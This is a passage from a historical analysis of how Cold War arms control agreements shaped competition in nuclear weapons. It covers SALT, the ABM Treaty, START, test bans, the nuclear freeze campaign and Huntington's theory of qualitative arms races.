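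Still, the danger depended on more than the number of warheads. The Department of Defense history reports that in 1972 the Joint Chiefs considered a successful Soviet strike on American silos "extremely difficult, if not impossible", given the reliability and accuracy of Soviet missiles. Even if the silos were lost, American submarines could retaliate. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, saw little value in MIRVs on missiles that lacked accuracy and throw-weight. The warheads on America's Poseidon submarine missiles, however numerous, were too small to threaten Soviet silos.

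### The SS-11 and the SS-19

The American negotiators tried to restrain the growth of Soviet missiles, especially the SS-9, the largest in the Soviet force. Article II barred either side from converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The ban was meant to stop the Soviet Union from putting missiles like the SS-9 into hundreds of smaller silos.

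The two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the day of the signing, the American delegation stated that it would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation had refused a common definition, so this statement bound only the Americans.

The parties agreed that silos would not become "significantly" larger, which they took to mean no increase of more than 10 to 15 per cent in their dimensions. But a silo's volume depends on the square of its diameter, so a silo that is 15 per cent wider and no deeper has 1.15² = 1.32 times the volume. If it is also 15 per cent deeper, it has 1.15³ = 1.52 times the volume. Designers could also use the existing space better. On two of the new Soviet missiles, gas pushed the missile out of the silo before its engine lit, so the silo needed less empty room for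 exhaust.

The largest light missile in 1972 was the Soviet SS-11. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union replaced many SS-11s with the SS-19, which was much larger but still fitted into rebuilt SS-11 silos. The throw-weights below come from the data attached to the 1991 START treaty.

| | SS-11 | SS-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Throw-weight, kg | 1,200 | 4,350 |
| Separately aimed warheads | 1 | 6 |
| Warheads per tonne of throw-weight | 0.8 | 1.4 |

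Most of the increase in warheads per launcher came from the bigger missile. Throw-weight per launcher rose by a factor of 3.6, while the number of warheads per tonne rose by a factor of only 1.7. By 1985 the Soviet Union had 360 SS-19s, carrying 2,160 warheads, in silos that had once held 360 warheads.

The SS-19 was a heavy missile by the American definition, and critics in Washington called it a breach of the agreement's spirit, though it was hard to call it a breach of the text. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* discusses a different charge, that the Soviet Union had built new silos after the deadline and described them as launch-control facilities. Unlike the complaint about the SS-19, this charge concerned something the agreement counted.

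A cap on launchers favours large missiles, whereas the cap on total carrier tonnage had favoured small ships such as *Ranger*. Soviet planners could choose the SS-19 over a smaller missile without giving up any launchers. Missile size was limited only by cost, the dimensions of the silo and any definition of a "heavy" missile that the two governments could agree on.

### Launchers and warheads, 1970 to 1985

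The table shows each side's missile launchers and total strategic warheads. The warhead totals include bombs and missiles on aircraft, as the Pentagon's published totals did. The 1985 figures are rounded estimates, and published counts for that year differ by several hundred.

| | US missile launchers | Soviet missile launchers | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | about 1,600 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
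| 1972 | 1,710 | about 2,100 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1980 | 1,710 | about 2,350 | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| 1985 | about 1,670 | about 2,350 | about 11,000 | about 9,500 |

American bombers carried roughly 2,000 of the warheads in both 1970 and 1980. That leaves about one warhead per American missile in 1970 and about four in 1980, with exactly the same number of launchers. The Soviet force went from one warhead per missile in 1972 to nearly four in 1985.

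People at the time used other counts. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a study based on American archives, quotes a June 1972 letter in which Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the number of warheads at about 5,900 on American missiles and 3,700 on Soviet ones. Both numbers are well above the number deployed at the time, so Haig was probably counting the warheads that the permitted launchers could carry later.

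The land-based Soviet missiles show the effect most clearly. Firmage and Henry's *Vladivostok and Beyond* warned in 1975 that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 warheads on its silo-based missiles to 6,700 or more by 1985. At the start of 1985 it had 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each, 360 SS-19s with six, 150 SS-17s with four and 580 older missiles with one. That comes to 6,420 warheads on 1,398 launchers, within about 5 per cent of what Firmage and Henry had predicted the limits would allow.

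### Did the freeze lead to MIRVs?

Capability per launcher rose under the freeze, but most of the American rise was already under way. Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, years before the freeze. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968, and the first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service in June 1970. Kieninger dates the first deployments a little later, to 1971 or 1972.

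The limit on American launchers wasn't binding either, because the United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated much of SALT I as Nixon's national security adviser, pointed out in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the agreed totals matched the force the Pentagon had chosen before anyone was thinking about arms control.

The Pentagon's earlier plans are better evidence than anyone's recollection. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which planned forces up to 1972, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 400 of them with MIRVs, and putting MIRVed Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines. Each submarine had 16 launch tubes, for a total of 496. When the United States declared its forces to the Soviet Union in 1979, it had that same number of submarine launchers for MIRVed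 missiles, and 550 MIRVed Minutemen, 150 more than McNamara had planned. Even if SALT I was responsible for all 150, which is unlikely, it added 300 warheads to a force of about 9,000.

McNamara's plan suggests a different link between the freeze on launchers and the rise of multiple warheads. MIRVs were a cheap way to increase firepower, so he could add warheads while holding the number of missiles constant. The prospect of better missiles made it easier to stop building more of them, and a government that had already stopped could accept a freeze without giving anything up.

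The freeze probably did constrain the Soviet Union. Its ICBM force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I years, according to Russian Life (2007), and it was adding about 200 a year. But Soviet designers had started on better missiles before they faced any limit. The CIA saw the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in June 1969. In October 1972, a CIA official told a White House committee that the existence of a big new Soviet missile had been confirmed. The agreement had been signed less than five months earlier, which was too little time to design an ICBM. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them in 1974.

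It is harder to tell whether the freeze made the Soviet Union put more warheads on its missiles, or do so sooner, than it would have with unlimited silos. The freeze gave it a motive, since it could no longer add launchers on land, but it also wanted to match the Americans regardless of the freeze, and the effects of these two motives can't be separated using the numbers.

We can roughly estimate what the freeze prevented. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 200 ICBMs a year for the five years of the agreement, it would have had 1,000 more. At the 1985 average of 4.6 warheads per launcher, those would have carried about 4,600 warheads, nearly as many as the Soviet ICBM force gained from MIRVs. This is close to an upper limit, because Soviet leaders might have slowed down once they had caught up, or been unable to afford both more silos and better missiles. But even a much smaller number would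 be a meaningful reduction.

More direct evidence suggests that the agreement created pressure for new weapons through domestic politics. The Department of Defense history records that the Joint Chiefs supported the SALT process on condition that research and development continued on new strategic weapons. Officials also kept programmes going as "bargaining chips" to trade away later, which Garthoff (1978), in *Salt I*, thought could itself add to the competition. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that one reason to support the agreement was that it had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

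### The ban that nobody negotiated

Kieninger takes his title from Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the chief American negotiator. In June 1969 Smith warned Nixon's National Security Council that if some weapons were left unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His alternative, which he called "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs and mobile launchers. Nixon did not let him present it to the Soviets, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed.

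A ban on MIRVs had to come early, while each side could still verify the other's compliance. Radar and satellites could observe a flight test in which one missile released several warheads, but once a tested missile was in its silo, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it carried. The United States had made seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile by June 1969, with 21 more planned over the following year. It had finished testing by the summer of 1970, so a test ban would then have stopped only the Soviet Union.

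In April 1970, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs that would have allowed their production and required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have allowed testing and required no inspectors. Each side wanted to allow the stage it still needed. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American offer to fail, so they could satisfy Congress without giving up MIRVs. In June 1970, John McCloy, the chairman of the president's advisory committee on arms control, wrote to Nixon that the country was heading for an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition".

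Kissinger later gave three reasons for going ahead with MIRVs. They were the only funded strategic programme that could answer the Soviet build-up. American officials doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten their silos. And the Soviet negotiators had ignored hints that they might raise the subject of a ban. Garthoff, a senior member of the American delegation, rejected the idea that Washington had ever left room for a deal, since it gave the Soviet side no reason to think it was serious. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* disputes Kissinger's suggestion that no one had told him what a world of multiple warheads would be like. The Senate had done so in 1970, when it voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of strategic weapons.

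Garthoff judged SALT I a substantial achievement on balance. He thought its main shortcoming was the failure to restrain offensive arms, and especially to ban MIRVs while that was still possible. Kieninger is harsher and writes that the agreement "spurred the arms race". But Kieninger's own chronology better supports Garthoff's view. American officials already wanted MIRVs when they negotiated a freeze that didn't limit them, so the missing limit was more a result of the MIRV programme than a cause of it.

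The United States had wanted MIRVs left out of the freeze, but the omission soon worked against it. By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs would greatly strengthen the Soviet Union, whose larger missiles could carry more warheads. He tried to persuade Brezhnev to accept a freeze on MIRV tests for land-based missiles, which would have left only the United States with land-based MIRVs. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev refused it.

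Ten years later Kissinger wrote in the *Time* essay that the SALT limits had counted delivery vehicles just as the number and accuracy of warheads were making such a count irrelevant. He also warned that deeper cuts could make matters worse. Under the second SALT treaty, about 5,000 Soviet land-based warheads would face 1,054 American launchers, a ratio of less than 5 to 1. President Reagan's 1982 proposal would have reduced these to 2,500 warheads and at most 400 launchers, raising the ratio to more than 6 to 1. Kissinger proposed replacing existing missiles over ten years with perhaps 500 single-warhead missiles on each side, so that a limit on launchers would again limit warheads.

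### From one limit to several

The next round of talks began in November 1972. Two years later, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on the outline of a treaty that would allow each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. This was the first limit on MIRVs, but a high one. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, noted that both sides could continue with most of their planned weapons, and that the limits would not restrict them until they reached those numbers.

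Each side could observe the other's flight tests but not the contents of its silos, so the outline also included a counting rule based on tests. If a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as MIRVed, whatever it carried.

The definition of a "heavy" missile took longer to settle and was still open in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975). SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, defined a heavy missile as any ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light missile then in service. That missile was the SS-19, with which the Soviet Union had exploited the earlier lack of a definition.

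SALT II had several other clauses that limited what each launcher could do:

- The text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* allows a rebuilt silo to be no more than 32 per cent larger in volume. This replaced the vague limit on "dimensions", and matches a silo 15 per cent wider and no deeper.
- Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light.
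- A missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from those of an existing missile, or if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant in any stage.
- No existing type of ICBM could carry more warheads than it had carried in tests. This meant six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The one new type could carry up to ten.
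- At most 820 ICBM launchers could be for MIRVed missiles.

Together, the last two clauses put a ceiling on each side's warheads without anyone having to count them. If a side has *n* launchers of each type and each can carry up to *w* warheads, its total can't exceed the sum of *n* × *w* over all types. SALT II limited both *n* and *w*, whereas SALT I had limited only *n*.

The US Senate never approved the treaty, because Carter set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments said they would observe it anyway. The Soviet force of 1985 suggests that the limits had an effect. It included 818 MIRVed ICBMs (308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s), two below the limit. American analysts thought the SS-18 could have carried 20 warheads or more, but it stayed at ten. Kieninger mentions intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by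 the mid-1980s, more than twice what the Soviet Union had. Analysts of the period often overestimated Soviet plans, so the treaty can't account for the whole difference.

### The SS-25 and the 5 per cent rule

The rule on new types soon caused a dispute. The Soviet Union declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its one permitted new missile. In 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, a smaller truck-carried missile with a single warhead. It called the SS-25 a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

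The Reagan administration replied that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by far more than 5 per cent. Soviet officials answered that the Americans had left part of the older missile's payload out of their calculation. The treaty let each side measure the other's missiles only from a distance, by tracking flights and recording radio signals, and by the mid-1980s the SS-13 was old and there were few recent tests to observe. The data the two governments exchanged in 1991 listed throw-weights of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, a 67 per cent difference that would make the SS-25 a new type.

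A 5 per cent rule works only if both sides agree on what to measure and what the old model's value was. It also does not distinguish between harmful and harmless changes. A mobile missile with one warhead, close to what Kissinger had recommended in 1983, is hard to find and a poor weapon for a first strike. The United States was itself planning a small single-warhead missile, which would have been its second new type after the ten-warhead MX.

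### Limits on new kinds of defence

The ABM Treaty went further than the Interim Agreement, because it banned some successors before anyone had built them. It allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Article V prohibited the parties from developing, testing or deploying anti-missile systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. An agreed statement also prohibited interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead, although the Interim Agreement allowed offensive missiles to carry several.

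The treaty allowed both sides to modernise fixed land-based systems and did not forbid research. The line between permitted and forbidden work fell roughly where a device left the laboratory for field tests, which the other side might hope to observe. That line came under strain after 1983, when President Reagan started a large research programme on space-based defences. In 1985 the administration argued that the ban on testing did not apply to technologies unknown in 1972, such as lasers. Several of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, and Congress refused to fund tests that relied on this new interpretation.

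For thirty years neither country deployed a defence of the kinds listed in Article V. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational, while the Soviet Union kept the system around Moscow. The treaty was only one reason, since the defences of the time were also expensive and an attacker could overwhelm them. But the United States withdrew in 2002 to build systems the treaty prohibited and then put interceptors on ships, so the ban had held back at least some successors.

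American officials had justified MIRVs largely as a way to get through Soviet defences, and Firmage and Henry describe a common hope that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to build more offensive weapons. After 1972 the treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, and soon to 100, yet both went on to deploy thousands of additional warheads. The MIRV programmes continued after losing their original justification because they had gained other uses and supporters.

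### Treaties that counted warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It assigned every type of missile a fixed number of warheads, required the Soviet Union to cut its total throw-weight by nearly half, and banned new types of heavy missile. Inspectors could visit missile bases, which Moscow had refused to allow during SALT. START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never came into force.

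New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors could check the number by looking under the nose cone of a missile they selected. The counting rule was looser for bombers. Each counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more, because neither country normally kept bombers loaded.

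Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and President Donald Trump called for a new and better agreement instead of an extension. By then the United States had reduced its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each, but many could still carry three. Either country could now add warheads to existing missiles without building new launchers.

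## Limits on nuclear testing and the campaign to freeze new designs

The SALT agreements limited missiles and launchers, whereas a limit on nuclear testing applies earlier, while a weapon is still being designed. A laboratory that can't test warheads can still design new ones, but it can't be sure they will work, and a cautious military won't want to rely on them.

Designers needed tests because a warhead's behavior is hard to calculate. In the first stage of a modern strategic warhead, the "primary," ordinary explosives squeeze a few kilograms of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts. The energy from the primary then compresses and ignites the fuel in the second stage. Designers put much of their effort into raising the explosive energy a warhead releases per kilogram, called the yield-to-weight ratio, and their progress made it practical to fit several warheads on one missile.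 *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) describes a major improvement called boosting, in which designers put a few grams of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, into the core. At about 100 million degrees, these fuse and release a burst of neutrons, which speeds up the chain reaction just before the core flies apart.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

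By the mid-1950s, fallout had turned much of the public against atmospheric tests. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history from the mid-1980s, American officials resisted a halt because they thought the need for more advanced weapons far outweighed the danger to health. President Eisenhower's science advisers disagreed, judging that a ban would serve American security given how the American and Soviet programmes compared. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, after a record 116 explosions that year, and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

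The moratorium applied only to nuclear explosions. Laboratories kept their staff and went on designing weapons. Los Alamos, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, also ran a few dozen warhead safety experiments with nuclear yields equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower let the formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959 but promised to announce any new test in advance, and neither side tested for another twenty months.

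On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. Within 60 days it had set off at least 30 explosions in the atmosphere, including one that American analysts put at 57 megatons. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), written a week after the announcement, judged that the Soviet Union's technical reasons to test had grown over time. Soviet designers needed tests for missile defences, for lighter warheads and for designs that used less plutonium or uranium. Work on the test sites had been under way for many months, but the agency also thought the Berlin crisis had played a major part in the decision.

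The moratorium delayed Soviet tests for nearly three years but probably didn't reduce their number, according to a rough estimate based on the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. At its 1958 rate of 34 tests a year, the Soviet Union would have carried out 136 from 1959 to 1962. It carried out 138, all in the last sixteen months. The United States carried out 106 tests in the same four years, far fewer than it would have at its 1958 rate, but it had rushed many tests through in 1958 because it expected the moratorium.

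The United States was also less ready to resume testing. It carried out tests within two weeks, but they were small underground shots with a mainly political purpose. Its full series in the Pacific did not begin until the spring of 1962. In his January 1963 *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) ruled out "again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

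However, a pause does not always end in a burst of tests. The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing for eighteen months from August 1985, while the United States continued. After the pause, the Soviet Union carried out 23 tests in 1987 and 16 in 1988, fewer than the 27 it carried out in 1984. By then its government wanted a permanent ban.

### Underground tests and the 150-kiloton limit

President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first tried to ban all tests, but they could not agree on how many times a year each side could inspect suspicious tremors on the other's territory. Kennedy came down to seven inspections and Khrushchev offered three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it.

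The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not limit the number or size of underground tests, as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. The American Joint Chiefs supported the treaty in return for four safeguards, including a continuing programme of underground tests and well-supported laboratories.

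| Period | Limit on testing | US tests per year | Soviet tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | none for almost all of the period | 23.5 | 10.3 |
| 1959–60 | no tests | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | none after August 1961 | 53.0 | 69.0 |
| 1964–75 | underground only | 36.1 | 17.8 |
| 1976–84 | underground, up to 150 kilotons | 17.6 | 24.8 |

Both countries tested more often after the 1963 treaty than before the moratorium, and they kept producing new designs. American designers developed the small warheads of Minuteman III and Poseidon through underground tests. The treaty did hold back research that needed high-altitude explosions. In 1962 a megaton-range American test 400 kilometres up had unexpectedly damaged distant satellites. Missile-defence designers wanted to know how such explosions would affect radars and communications, and in the 1980s they were still complaining that they could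 not find out.

In 1974 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to a treaty limiting each underground weapon test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They wanted a quick agreement for a summit meeting, so they chose a limit high enough to avoid most disputes about verification. The laboratories intended to test right up to the limit, so the two countries agreed in a side understanding to excuse "one or two slight unintended breaches per year". Both countries said they would respect the limit from 1976, although the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

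The 150-kiloton limit barely slowed new designs. Engineers could test a complete primary, and a second stage with its output reduced, without exceeding it. The United States developed the W88 submarine warhead, with a yield of more than 400 kilotons, during this period. The country tested about half as often after 1976, but the annual total had already fallen from 56 in 1968 to 24 in 1971, so the treaty can't explain the decline.

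A much lower limit would have had more effect. Von Hippel and colleagues calculated that boosting begins only after about 1 per cent of the core has split. For a practical core of at least two kilograms of plutonium, this means a yield of about 0.4 kilotons. A primary needs about 10 kilotons to drive a second stage efficiently, so designers could not have tested a complete primary for a strategic warhead under a one-kiloton limit. The House of Representatives voted in 1986 to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

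### What the laboratories expected to lose

In 1985 C. Paul Robinson, a senior manager at Los Alamos, told Congress that under a complete test ban, designers would be unable to confirm that they had working weapons for new kinds of Soviet target. His examples included warheads that manoeuvre past defences, warheads that burrow underground to destroy command posts, and perhaps weapons that disable mobile missiles with microwaves. Von Hippel and colleagues quote the testimony at length.

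Supporters of a ban largely agreed that it would stop such weapons, and wanted it for that reason. Like MIRVs, weapons aimed at the other side's missiles and commanders give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Robinson's side thought the same weapons would deter the Soviet leadership.

The laboratories also warned that they would lose confidence in existing weapons. They cited the warhead of the Polaris A1 submarine missile, whose mechanical safety device began to jam with age, so that many warheads would have exploded with a much reduced yield. Repairs failed, and the laboratories replaced the warhead with a new design that needed tests. Supporters replied that better manufacture and regular replacement of the device would have worked too. They also said that technicians could generally inspect warheads without exploding them and rebuild them to the original specification. Opponents doubted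 this because materials and factory methods change over the decades, so each rebuilt warhead would differ slightly from the one the designers had tested.

Some supporters of these limits conceded that confidence in the warheads would fall, but thought this would make war less likely. Doubts about reliability would discourage a first strike more than they would weaken deterrence, because a surprise attack on a thousand silos, unlike retaliation against cities, requires almost every warhead to work.

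### Forsberg's total freeze

The freeze campaign of the 1980s sought to stop both new missiles and new warheads. Its founder, Randall Forsberg, was a defence researcher and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner recounts that Forsberg urged American peace groups to demand that both superpowers halt production, though some of the groups wanted the United States to halt alone. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* appeared in April 1980. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she said the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral".

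The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes a proposal under which both countries would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. They would also stop testing and assembling warheads; testing, producing and deploying nuclear missiles; and building aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. They could repair existing weapons, or replace them with others of the same type, until they agreed on reductions. New submarines could replace old ones if they carried existing missiles.

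Forsberg's supporters thought earlier agreements such as SALT I had failed because they let governments keep improving their weapons. The freeze reversed the usual starting point of a negotiation. The Federation of American Scientists explained in 1982 that an activity would continue only if negotiators saw no way to stop it or if including it in the freeze would hopelessly complicate the talks.

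Each prohibition also covered a gap left by the others. A test ban alone would let a country produce thousands more warheads of an existing design, and a deployment ban alone would let it stockpile new missiles to deploy if the agreement collapsed. The freeze would also stop missile tests, which would gradually reduce each side's confidence that its missiles were accurate enough for a first strike.

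Supporters also expected a total freeze to be easier to verify than a partial one. If all missile factories had to close, any sign of production would suggest a violation, whereas under a partial freeze inspectors would have to work out what each open factory was making and in what numbers. *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg's November 1982 *Scientific American* article, gave this as a reason to halt production, testing and deployment together.

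In April 1982 a poll found that 74 per cent of Americans favoured a verifiable freeze by both sides, and that November voters approved versions of it in 25 of 28 state and local ballots. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but with so many amendments that opponents also claimed victory. The resolution imposed no obligations, and some members voted both for it and for the new MX missile.

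### The Reagan administration's objections

Feiveson and von Hippel quote President Reagan as saying that a freeze would "only codify existing Soviet advantages". The Soviet Union had deployed three new types of ICBM in the previous ten years and the United States none. A freeze would have stopped the MX, the Trident II submarine missile and two new bombers just as the United States was about to catch up. Supporters answered that the forces were roughly equal overall, because the United States had more warheads and many more long-range bombers. Reagan and the supporters were both right about the weapons they chose to count. A freeze preserves the ratio of forces on the day it begins, so the two sides have to agree on who is ahead.

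The administration also argued that American forces would decay under a freeze, but the freeze's supporters have turned out to be largely right that they would not. They predicted that the B-52 bombers of the early 1960s could keep flying into the next century if factories went on making parts, and the US Air Force still flies the last model. Critics had a better argument about air defences, which the freeze did not originally cover. Even a well-maintained bomber becomes less useful if the other side can keep improving its radars and interceptors. The House resolution added air defences to the freeze, but critics pointed out that limits on them would be even harder to verify.

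Opponents also objected that a freeze would block safer designs along with dangerous ones. In 1966 an American bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain, and conventional explosives in its bombs scattered plutonium around the village. Newer explosives were much less likely to go off in an accident, but they burned differently, so designers had to adjust the warhead and test it again. Supporters of a freeze replied that the laboratories could make and test such changes before a ban began. The warheads on American submarine missiles still use the older explosive, but the navy chose it to save weight, before any ban prevented a change.

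The freeze would also have stopped both sides from replacing MIRVed missiles in silos with mobile single-warhead ones. The MIRVed missiles, which were more dangerous, would have stayed in place until the two sides negotiated reductions. Supporters could promise that reductions would follow, but the initial agreement would not have required any.

### The 1996 ban and warheads without tests

The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. In 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. Its preamble, in the text published by Justice Canada, describes a test ban as "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". According to the Acronym Institute, thirteen states, including Mexico, Iran and Pakistan, had wanted the preamble to say that the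 treaty should "end" both the development and the improvement of these weapons.

The treaty has never entered into force, because eight of the states that must ratify it have not done so and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The major powers have still kept to a moratorium on testing, although there are disputed allegations of very small tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the American substitute for testing, a "stockpile stewardship" programme that relies partly on computer simulation. Scientists check their models against laser experiments and data from more than a thousand past tests. They also run "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Technicians take sample warheads apart every year to look for signs of ageing.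 By the late 1990s the programme cost more than four billion dollars a year.

The laboratories have kept the old warheads in service without a nuclear test, which weakens their earlier argument about reliability. But the United States, which introduced dozens of types of nuclear explosive in the half-century before its last test, has not put a newly designed one into service since. This is partly because the end of the Cold War removed much of the demand for new warheads.

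Engineers could still improve everything around the nuclear explosive. In 1997 the United States introduced an earth-penetrating bomb, one of the weapons on Robinson's list, by putting an existing bomb in a hardened case. A new fuze later made its most numerous submarine warhead considerably better at destroying silos. France went further and built new warheads with the help of simulations, using a deliberately conservative design from its last test series in 1995 and 1996. The preamble's milder wording therefore fits what happened. Still, SALT I let the number of warheads per missile quadruple, while the test moratorium has for three decades kept American designers from fielding any nuclear explosive very different from those they had tested.

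### What it took to verify a test ban

A nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments can pick up thousands of kilometres away, so a test is easier to detect from abroad than a new design or a factory assembling warheads. But small explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1958 experts at an international conference proposed a network of 160 to 170 staffed monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, which they thought could identify explosions of one to five kilotons. American scientists soon showed that a country could muffle a test by a factor of 100 or more by conducting it in a large underground cavity. Supporters of a ban replied that hiding a 100-kiloton test this way would require a cavity 150 metres wide and two kilometres underground.

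Verification has become much better since then. *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* is Chernenko's November 2026 interview with Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce the 1996 treaty. More than 90 per cent of its planned 337 monitoring facilities are ready. They detect vibrations in the ground, air and sea and sample the air for radioactive particles. About 250 experts were in Namibia to rehearse an on-site inspection, although the organisation can't carry out a real one until the treaty enters into force. The organisation costs more than 100 million dollars a year to run, a small fraction of what the United States spends on maintaining its warheads without tests.

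Very small tests could still escape notice. Floyd put the monitors' detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, according to Tandon (2026) in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*. That is close to the yield at which von Hippel and colleagues estimate boosting begins, 0.4 kilotons (400 tonnes). A country that tested secretly below the detection limit could learn something about weapons physics, but to test a modern primary at full power without being detected, it would have to muffle the explosion. American officials say that China muffled an explosion in June 2020. China denies this, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion.

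President Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025. *State Dept* (Reuters, 2026) reported that by March 2026 officials had not decided what a testing programme would look like. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use their own tests to catch up. China has carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,030, so a ban on new tests preserves a large American lead in test data.

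## What economics says about quotas and quality

In *Arms Races* (1958), published fourteen years before SALT I, the political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that agreements limiting the number of weapons would lead rivals to build better ones, and he thought this a good thing. He distinguished quantitative races, in which states expand the forces they already have, from qualitative races, in which they replace those forces with new and more effective kinds, though most races have some of both.

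Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon, in which the side with more money and determination pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead. He compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, because each new weapon devalues the old stock and both sides start again. Britain led Germany by 63 to 26 in older battleships, but HMS *Dreadnought* made those ships obsolete, and by 1908 Britain had authorised only twelve of the new type to Germany's nine. Huntington concluded that rapid innovation keeps rivals roughly equal. He also thought it put less strain on a country, since the money for new forces comes from the old ones and not from civilian life.

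Huntington thought both effects made war less likely. He therefore wanted agreements to limit numbers, which governments can control more easily than the course of science. A quantitative agreement, he wrote, "tends to channel competition into qualitative areas", whereas a ban on innovation would encourage rivals to pile up the weapons they had. Critics later faulted SALT I for diverting competition in this way. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its director, Jeremy Stone, objected that one side might win a round of the qualitative race and not wait for the other to catch up.

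Huntington gave no evidence that agreements on numbers have this effect. His best examples of innovation come from races without a treaty, such as the naval race of the 1850s, when France had far fewer sailing warships than Britain and moved first to steam and then to iron armour. These examples do suggest that the side behind in numbers is the most likely to innovate under a cap, because it has the most to gain from a fresh start. But a table printed with the 1987 version includes a rivalry that shifted towards numbers. It classes the naval rivalry between Britain and the United States as partly qualitative until 1921 and purely quantitative from 1922 to 1930, when the Washington Treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number.

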